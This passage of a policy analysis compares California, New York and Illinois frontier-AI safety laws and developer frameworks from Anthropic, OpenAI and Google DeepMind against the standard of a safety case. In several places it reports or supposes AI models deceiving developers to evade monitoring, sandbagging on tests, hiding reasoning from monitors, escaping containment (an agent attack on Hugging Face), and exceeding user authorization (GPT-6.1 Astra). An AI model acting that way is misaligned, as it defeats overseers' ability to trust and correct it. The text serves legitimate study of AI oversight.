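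The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exception by showing that a competitor's model already gives the same dangerous answers.

### What California requires

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with," and publish its framework. The framework describes how the company approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

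The transparency report is due by the time the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer's report must give the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, as well as the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It doesn't have to mention catastrophic risk. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all of this in a system card.

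A large developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state can therefore learn about a dangerous model before its release, whereas a European Model Report isn't due until the model goes on the market. But a developer whose framework doesn't commit it to making such assessments may have none to summarize. The summaries are confidential. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements.

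Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute covers four kinds of incident:

1. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
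4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

Under the first category, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if somebody is hurt as a result. The third category has the same limit. An escape like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would be reportable only if it injured someone, caused a catastrophe, or involved the kind of deception in the fourth category.

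California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers, although they have some of the same duties. Lawmakers had earlier proposed a maximum of $10 million. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the California maximum is 0.01% of revenue per violation, while the maximum European fine is 3%.

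### Does California require proof?

The best argument that it does starts from the duty to "comply with" the framework. If a company's framework promises to release a model only when the remaining risk is acceptable, a company that releases one without good grounds for thinking the risk is acceptable breaks its framework and therefore the law. The framework must also cover how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides on deployment, which is hard to do without some idea of what would be adequate. And no frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. The exception for statements made in good faith covers only reasonable ones, so a company that calls its model safe needs some evidence.

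All of this depends on what the company chose to promise or claim. The statute requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each matter, but it sets no maximum level of risk that the approach must meet. No official has to accept the framework or the transparency report before release. In its findings, the legislature says that it intends to create "more transparency" and that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

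Suppose two developers each have a model that helps data analysts solve 25 of the 40 hacking exercises. In its framework, the first developer rules out general release if analysts solve 20 or more. The second says only that its senior managers will consider the results. If both developers release their models generally, the first has broken the law. The second has probably complied, as long as its managers considered the results and its report describes them honestly.

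The statute therefore makes a precise promise riskier for a company than a vague one. The first developer could also raise its limit to 30 before releasing the model. It would have to publish a justification, but the statute sets no standard for the quality of that justification. The text fits a duty to describe and be honest much better than a duty to prove safety. The bill's history is consistent with this reading, since the California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

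### New York's additions

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the original text with one much closer to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
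|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| What the framework does | "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten matters | "describes in detail how" it "handles" them | Same as California |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

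The words "in detail" in New York's law could matter. A developer whose framework says only that managers will consider the results might satisfy California's law, but it has hardly described in detail how it handles thresholds. New York's Attorney General would therefore have a better argument against the second developer in the example, although that developer could still comply by describing a weak policy at length.

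New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. It need not mention safety, so filing one is not equivalent to getting the permission that an offshore operator needs.

The strongest argument for reading the Act as more demanding is based on the powers of the new office within the Department of Financial Services that will administer it. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to make developers submit their reasons for thinking a model's risk is acceptable, which would bring New York's requirements close to those for the European Model Report. But the Act doesn't expressly let the office set a limit on risk or stop a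 release because the developer's reasons are poor.

### What an Illinois auditor has to check

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), was the first state law to require outside audits of these developers. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, two years later than in Illinois. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the 2030 date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

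The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party each year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Under that section, the developer must publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal-use assessments, and avoid false statements. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules.

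The auditor mostly checks whether the company followed its own framework. In the earlier example, where the model scored 13 and the developer's limit was 20, an auditor would check that the developer ran the test as its framework describes, recorded the score correctly and applied the right safeguards. The audit clause doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 20 was a sensible limit or whether the exercises predict attacks on real systems. Lord Cullen criticized railway auditors for the same omission after the Ladbroke Grove crash.

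The audit requirement can also be read more strongly, because the ban on misleading statements is in the same section. If the developer's transparency report claims that a score of 13 shows the model can't help anyone attack a power station, an auditor of the whole section should check whether that claim is misleading. She would have to examine the evidence and reasoning behind it, much as a reviewer of a safety case would. The Act's requirement that auditors have experience working with experts in frontier model safety also makes more sense on this reading. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audit as a move from transparency to independent verification.

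This reading seems right, but it covers only the claims the company makes. A company that publishes its scores without saying what they imply gives the auditor little to test. The Act also excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. An auditor could therefore find that a company complied fully even though its model is dangerous.

The Act does more to secure the auditor's independence and access:

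- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings.
- The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may insist that she read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

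The Act allows redactions even when those officials request access to the report, so they may have to judge a finding without seeing the trade secrets or security details behind it. Because the audit is annual, a company could release a model and replace it with another before an auditor looks at either. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the Attorney General can enforce the Act.

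### California's verification bodies

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organization", an AI auditor that the state has recognized as having "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks" of an AI system. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for recognition and the procedures for suspending or removing an organization (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider an organization's technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the companies it assesses.

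These organizations could examine safety more directly than an Illinois auditor, because they must have expertise in assessing risk. But the law defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law, which suggests that these audits would also focus on compliance. An earlier draft would have set up a commission to publish "advanced safety standards" as well as minimum ones, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no such commission.

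Companies have one incentive to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use the audit to argue that it took care. How much this should help depends on the standards, which the agency has not yet identified.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. In its summary of a 2025 version, the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) describes minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. California's frontier law, SB 53, requires no audit, and the registry alone can't change that. It could still help developers find qualified auditors for audits under Illinois law.

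### Whether federal law will replace these duties

At the beginning of December 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way where that happens. Over the past year the main attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). But the executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so the courts may decide some of these questions before Congress does.

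The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says its main provisions would require frontier developers to publish information about models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents, and submit to review by independent verification organizations. An earlier discussion draft required audits every six months, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes these as checks on whether companies follow their own safety plans. Federal audits could therefore have the same limitation as those in Illinois.

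As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so a state probably could not require a full safety case. In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she has released a section-by-section summary but not the full text. Under her version, a state could still require developers to prove that their risks are acceptable, if it could show that such a law was more protective. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce theirs.

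## What AI developers write and publish

The state laws mostly hold companies to their own promises and claims, so their effect depends a lot on what the companies choose to write. Anthropic publishes risk reports that come close to safety cases. OpenAI has described what a safety case for a training run should contain, and says it now uses safety cases. Google DeepMind's framework includes safety cases. System cards still consist mainly of test results.

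### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The 2025 version of Anthropic's main framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, called for an "affirmative case" for highly capable future models. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies, this case had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

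Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on models that Anthropic had already released. The nine routes to catastrophic harm come from this report, which concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal stress-testing team and METR reviewed the report and had access to the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. According to Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report*, the company also asked both reviewers whether it was right to withhold them.

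Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, relies on regular reporting. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its safety goals. The board, two senior executives and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, can veto big advances in capability, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

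The new version also dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. This description comes from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of criticisms thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Anthropic's argument fails, its own leaders decide what happens next. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early policies all set conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards were not good enough.

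The policy lists what Anthropic will do alone separately from what it thinks every developer should have to do. thezvi objects that if the second list describes what it takes to keep the world safe, Anthropic's own plan is insufficient wherever it requires less. Anthropic could answer that some measures, perhaps including a pause, achieve little unless competitors adopt them too. But that answer doesn't apply to measures such as protecting model weights, which make Anthropic's models safer whatever its competitors do.

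Some of the Roadmap's goals are easier to test than the policy as a whole. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of becoming at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It promised a report comparing the two, and in October it declared the goal met, almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons filters, so a reviewer should ask whether the result also holds for chemical weapons. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had set the test and the deadline in advance.

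Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin calls the framework weaker than the policy and says it has no binding rules on internal use. If California's duty to follow a published framework applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic could break the policy without breaching that duty. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties in California and the EU, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

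### The argument in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August covers the period up to 15 July. Its argument about misalignment takes up more than 60 pages and has eight claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs how five of them combine. The post divides misalignment into types according to whether Anthropic knows about it and whether it appears across many inputs (pervasive) or only some (context-dependent). For each type, the risk is a product of roughly these probabilities:

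| Type of misalignment | The model has it | It would lead to great harm | Safeguards would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low (Claim 4, which also covers harm) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Invented numbers show which claims matter most. If "high" is 100%, "somewhat low" 40%, "low" 10% and "very low" 1%, and the unrated harm is cautiously assumed to be certain, the three rows come to 1%, 0.4% and 1%, or 2.4% in total. If the chance that safeguards fail in Claim 5 were 40% instead of 10%, the total would rise to 8.4%, because Claim 5 supports two of the rows. If unknown pervasive misalignment were ten times as likely as Claim 3 implies, the total would be 6%.

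Claim 3 has four supporting claims. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Experience with deliberately adversarial training and an examination of how Anthropic trained the models each make it "somewhat unlikely". The company concludes that it is very unlikely. On the same invented scale, multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 600, but this is correct only if the four reasons are independent. If they all share a weakness, the probability could be as high as 1 in 10. They probably share one to some degree, because a model that can fake good behaviour could pass the current assessment, and earlier models might have passed theirs the same way.

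That is why the post describes Claim 1 as the most important. Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, broadly the abilities they would need to do harm unnoticed. If this is false, the tests behind the other claims become less informative. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 similarly argued that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks. This reason gets weaker as models become more reliable.

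Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. This is the side-claim about completeness that authors often leave out, so its presence is to Anthropic's credit, although the company spends only about two pages on it. (Claim 8 covers misalignment that someone engineers deliberately.) Anthropic also lists doubts about its own argument:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
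- They might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

The list is useful to a reviewer, but naming a defeater doesn't remove it, and each of the four would weaken several claims.

Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report also contains that review. Such a review could catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't provide independent evidence that Claude is aligned, since a misaligned Claude might approve the argument too.

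### What made the ratings worse

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). The change makes the report more credible, because a company that wanted only to reassure readers would probably have kept the old rating. But Anthropic hasn't committed to stop at any particular rating, so readers can't tell how much further the risk could rise before Anthropic would act differently.

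The Risk Report also covers unreleased models. One of them, "Model 2", appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's best released model, and the company doesn't plan to release it. This coverage is unusually valuable because no European Model Report would include Model 2.

Another rating changed because a safeguard had been off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months, and Anthropic downgraded the rating it had given itself in February. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. The risk was probably smaller than if anonymous customers had used the unfiltered service. Even so, the February argument relied on a protection that was absent from a large amount of use, and no test of how well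 the filters work could have revealed that. A safeguards case needs separate evidence that the safeguards are on everywhere the developer claims they are.

Anthropic's Risk Report omits cyberattacks from its core threat models, except where they bear on misalignment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic should cover them anyway. A European Model Report based on this Risk Report would have to add them.

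### From a system card back to its evidence

New models can appear between Risk Reports, so a system card sometimes has to carry the argument for release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has the date 24 July, which is after the August report's cut-off and three weeks before its publication. Anthropic's conclusion about alignment in the card rests on these steps:

1. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model.
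2. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk "very low".
3. Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties.

This is an argument from similarity, much like the EU Code's comparison with a safe reference model. The first step needs evidence about the abilities that matter for misalignment, because a model can be weaker overall and still better at concealment. The second relies on an earlier Anthropic document, so a reader who doubts it has to look there for the reasons. The third comes from tests on Opus 5.

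Three weeks later the August report rated the risk from misalignment "low" instead of "very low". The two ratings may measure different things, since one covers a single model and the other covers misalignment across the company's models. But if the incidents behind the new rating also count against Fable 5, they weaken the card's argument for Opus 5. A developer that argues from similarity should therefore record which later conclusions depend on each rating and recheck them when the rating changes.

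The next release needed a different argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the company's most capable model at the time, so Anthropic couldn't point to a stronger predecessor. The two names refer to one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against certain dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A good inability argument would cover both versions, but an argument that relies on Fable's safeguards doesn't show that Mythos is safe.

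### Thresholds that move

Anthropic kept its August rating for automated AI research at "low", though according to ai.rud.is it seemed less confident than before. The company's best tests had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them or support an inability argument.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy is AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that the model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and the models it expects to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the company's research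 as a whole.

That is correct, but a reader of the card alone would misunderstand the company's position. The filing also matters more for safety, because a company that speeds up its research by using many models together could become dangerous before any single model meets the threshold. Outside reviewers had raised doubts earlier. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its low estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

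Anthropic has also changed what some thresholds mean. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover a model that could significantly help people make them. Version 3.3 of the policy covers only a model that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, and that the system card is wrong to call the change a clarification when the policy calls it a revision. A model that lets a competent team do a year's laboratory planning in a month but can't replace a leading virologist could have met the old definition but wouldn't meet the new one. Anthropic may have good reasons for thinking that expertise is the bottleneck, but it needs evidence for that claim, because every conclusion based on the new threshold depends on it.

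### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level could create new ones, and needs such safeguards during development even if OpenAI never intends to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

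The safeguards reports that OpenAI writes under this framework correspond to part of a safeguards case, since they cover the protections on a model rather than its abilities. To complete the case, OpenAI would also have to explain how much risk remains and why that risk is sufficiently low.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists five criteria for tracking a risk, one of which is that the risk is measurable. It includes sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, only as a topic for further research. This is awkward because a model that sandbags could appear to be below the framework's High level in all three tracked abilities.

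In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which mostly dates from 2023, as models approached or crossed its thresholds (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

### Safety cases for training

At the Critical level, an argument that starts at release starts too late. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training, where a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't cover internal or external deployment. The three technical parts amount to three claims:

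- **Alignment:** training does not reward misbehaviour, and tests would reveal it if the model misbehaved anyway.
- **Containment:** a model that misbehaves can't get out of its training environment.
- **Monitoring:** someone, or an automatic system, will notice misbehaviour and stop the run before it does serious harm.

If each claim had a 10% chance of failing in a particular run and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a thousand runs. But the failures probably aren't independent, because monitors detect misbehaviour partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and researchers use the same reasoning to judge whether a model recognises a test. If a model stopped writing down its intentions, the evidence for both alignment and monitoring would be weaker. OpenAI tries to prevent this by keeping automated graders from seeing the reasoning.

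The guidelines also cover how people decide. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists "pre-mortems", in which staff describe in advance how a run might go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The pre-mortems could provide the skilled critic that Tim Kelly wanted every safety case to have. The research lead is a less suitable judge, because the run is probably their own project. thezvi would add the board and some technical staff, so that the decision doesn't depend on a single level of management.

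thezvi also thinks an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. This seems right. If only successful escapes count, then better containment will make the model look better aligned, although all that has changed is the strength of the walls.

He considers the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because they rely on listing risks, which leaves out any that nobody thought of. OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise, and in September it was still working on a framework to turn its practices into rules.

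By 18 November OpenAI listed safety cases among the "new processes" it had introduced. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It relies more on alignment and system-level controls in the later stages, when the model has wider access. Reviewing a model in stages is better than making a single argument shortly before release. But in September OpenAI had described its standard for safety cases as an aspiration, and two months is a short time to reach it, so "safety case" may now mean something less complete than it did then.

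One of OpenAI's newer claims, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, is that a "Control Room" can stop further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of receiving an order. A reviewer could test this with a drill, but would also have to ask how long it takes someone to give the order, because an agent that misbehaves at night might do its damage before then.

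### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's framework counts a red-teamed safety case among its levels of protection. It also has alert thresholds, meant to warn of dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a response plan for internal approval. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a passage from the 2025 version that lists three possible councils joined by "and/or", so outsiders can't tell which of them has to approve the plan. A response plan sets out what the company will do, but it isn't a safety case by itself, because someone still has to argue that those measures are enough.

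xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, so it has to justify its models to the AI Office in Model Reports. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which did not sign, could use a safety case to show that any model they offer in Europe complies with Article 55.

### Which documents are safety cases

Few company documents contain every part of a safety case.

| Document | What the company claims | Main evidence | Who decides | How close it is to a safety case |
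|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August Risk Report | The risk from misalignment is low | Arguments about abilities, behaviour and safeguards | Anthropic's leaders, with vetoes for the board and Trust on big advances | Nearly a full case |
| Anthropic's card for Opus 5 | There are no new alignment concerns | Tests, and a comparison with Fable 5 | Anthropic | Mostly a test report, with part of a case |
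| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards will sufficiently minimize severe risks | Capability tests and safeguards reports | OpenAI's leaders, with oversight by a board committee | A policy that calls for parts of a case |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Alignment, containment and monitoring will keep training safe | Checks on the training data, the model and the safeguards | The research lead, head of safety and chief scientist | An outline of a case |
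| Google DeepMind's response plan | The company will respond suitably to a warning | The test results that triggered the warning | One or more internal councils | Part of a case at most |

The August report has the structure of a safety case, with a main claim, supporting claims and a list of doubts. Its main omission is an argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic argues that the risk is low, but a low risk of a very large disaster could still be too high, and the company has set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The report also describes a period that had already ended, whereas a safety case should be ready before the decision it supports. Earlier reports were closer to safety cases in one respect, because they concentrated on particular models. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, included a section on observations that could change its assessment,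 much like the failure conditions in a European Model Report.

In every row, people inside the company make the decision. They sometimes decide against a release, as when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed what users had authorized. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users, according to thezvi. It is harder to predict whether the same people would release a model that customers loved but the safety case didn't support.

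## Mapping one document onto another

A developer with a new model may have to describe the same hacking test in a Model Report for the EU, a transparency report for California and a risk report of its own. It may also rely on the test in a safety case. It can copy much of the text between these documents, but they require different kinds of proof.

### What each document accepts as proof

| | Full safety case | EU Model Report | California transparency report | Company risk report |
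|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The developer must convince a reviewer that the system is safe | The developer must justify the risk, but nobody else has to agree before release | The developer must disclose, and the state has to prove a violation | The developer decides what it has to show |
| Acceptance criterion | A stated limit on risk, open to challenge | The developer's own risk tiers, with a safety margin | None | The developer's own, often a word such as "low" |
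| Argument structure | Explicit arguments link each claim to its evidence | A detailed justification in any form | None | The developer's choice |
| Evaluation standard | Whatever the claim needs | Valid and reproducible tests with thorough elicitation | None | The developer's own |
| Raw evidence | Everything behind each claim, for the reviewer | All relevant results, with at least five random samples per evaluation | Summaries | Whatever the developer includes |
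| Independent review | A reviewer examines the whole argument | Outsiders test the model, with two exceptions | The report describes how far outsiders took part | Optional |
| Publicity | Often confidential | Full report to the AI Office, and a public summary where necessary | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Updating | When something undermines the argument | The same, and at least every six months for most leading models | With each new or substantially modified model | Every three to six months at Anthropic |
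| Penalty | Work may not start without acceptance | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | None for a weak argument, though California can penalize a misleading one |

The first column describes industries in which the safety case needs a regulator's acceptance. An AI developer that writes one voluntarily has the same work to do, but nobody will stop the developer if the work is poor.

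The rules on testing are stricter for a Model Report than for a safety case. A safety case may use a crude test if its argument allows for the test's weaknesses, for example by setting a very cautious limit. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets a minimum standard for the tests in a full assessment, no matter how cautious the limit is. A company could therefore send the AI Office a report with excellent tests but a poor argument.

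California's law requires the least. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored it against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement. The principles come from a separate framework, so the scores don't show whether the law achieves its own aim of transparency. A more practical problem, according to the law firm Akerman, is that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

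### Where the parts of a safety case go

A company with a finished safety case can put most of it in a Model Report, though several parts will not carry over in full.

| Part of the safety case | Place in the Model Report | What may get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Justification that the risks are acceptable (Measure 7.2(1)) | A probability and time period, unless the company adds them |
| Scope | Model versions and expected use (7.1) | Little |
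| Argument | No single place | The reasoning from evidence to claim |
| Evidence | Risk analysis, test results and safeguards (7.3) | The link between each result and the claim it supports |
| Defeaters | Conditions under which the justification would fail (7.2(2)) | Doubts that exist already |
| Outside review | Reports from evaluators and security reviewers (7.4) | Criticism of the argument |
| Revision triggers | Grounds for an update (7.6) | Little |

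Defeaters are a poor match for the failure conditions. A defeater is often a doubt about the argument as it stands, such as whether hacking exercises predict success against real systems, whereas the failure conditions are foreseeable changes, such as a rise in the model's score. A company could therefore list every change that would undermine its justification without mentioning its doubt about the exercises. It has to allow for the limits of its tests in its safety margin and describe that margin. But the AI Office can't tell from a margin of 4 exercises which doubts the company had in mind, and no margin helps if the exercises measure the wrong skill.

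Outside review is also narrower under the Code than in a safety case. The evaluators whose reports go into the Model Report have tested the model or the company's security. A safety case reviewer also judges whether a test, even a well-run one, supports the claim. The closest equivalent is in the Code's rules on responsibility, which require someone to assure the board, or a similar body, that the company's risk processes are adequate. That person may work for the company, and the Model Report doesn't have to include their findings.

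The most serious loss is the reasoning from evidence to claim. Parts of it appear in several places, but nothing requires the company to connect them into a single argument. The company justifies its risk tiers in its Framework. The evaluation standard requires it to ensure that test results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test. In the Model Report, it justifies its description of each risk and its conclusion that the risks are acceptable.

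Suppose a company explains in its Framework that tier 2 is acceptable because nobody below apprentice level can break into critical infrastructure, and shows in the evaluation section that its exercises accurately predict results in hacking competitions. Even if both statements were true, the company would have no reason to think that the exercises predict attacks on infrastructure. In a safety case, the author would have to state that link as a side-claim, and a reviewer would notice if it had no support.

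The public may see even less of the reasoning. When the European Commission's Chapter requires a public summary of a Model Report, the summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but it can leave out the justification and the conditions under which the justification would fail, which are the parts closest to a safety case.

Conversely, the Model Report requires some information that a safety case may not need, so even a perfect safety case would not complete it. For example, a safety case for cyberattacks may have no use for the company's plans for the next six months or a new discovery about how to train models more cheaply.

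### One cyber claim in four documents

The invented developer from the hacking study wants to claim that version 3.2, with web search and code execution on, does not make a data analyst as good at hacking as an apprentice. Its safety case gives four reasons:

1. Analysts with the model solved 13 of 40 exercises on average, and apprentices solved 20.
2. The testers brought out the model's full ability. A log lists the prompts and automated agents they tried.
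3. The exercises need the same skills as attacks on infrastructure. Three security professionals compared them with twelve real break-ins.
4. The analysts tried as hard as attackers would, because they earned a bonus for each exercise they solved.

Only the first reason is a test result. An outside reviewer has doubts about the comparison with real break-ins and puts her confidence in the claim at 60%.

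In the Model Report's justification, the developer reuses all four reasons and adds its safety margin of 4 exercises. It names a score of 16 as a failure condition, because 16 plus the margin would put the model in tier 3. It also adds items the safety case didn't need, including random transcripts, scores for other versions of the model, the time and access its testers had, and a comparison of the cyber risk with safeguards and at full ability. The developer keeps the names of the exercises in the report because it goes to the AI Office unredacted.

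In California the claim may disappear altogether, because an attack that the analyst directs seems to fall outside the state's definition of catastrophic risk. The developer needs a different test, in which the model works alone. Suppose it solves 9 of the 40 exercises. The transparency report might read:

> We tested whether the model could carry out cyberattacks without human direction. It completed fewer than a quarter of our exercises. An outside evaluator ran part of the test.

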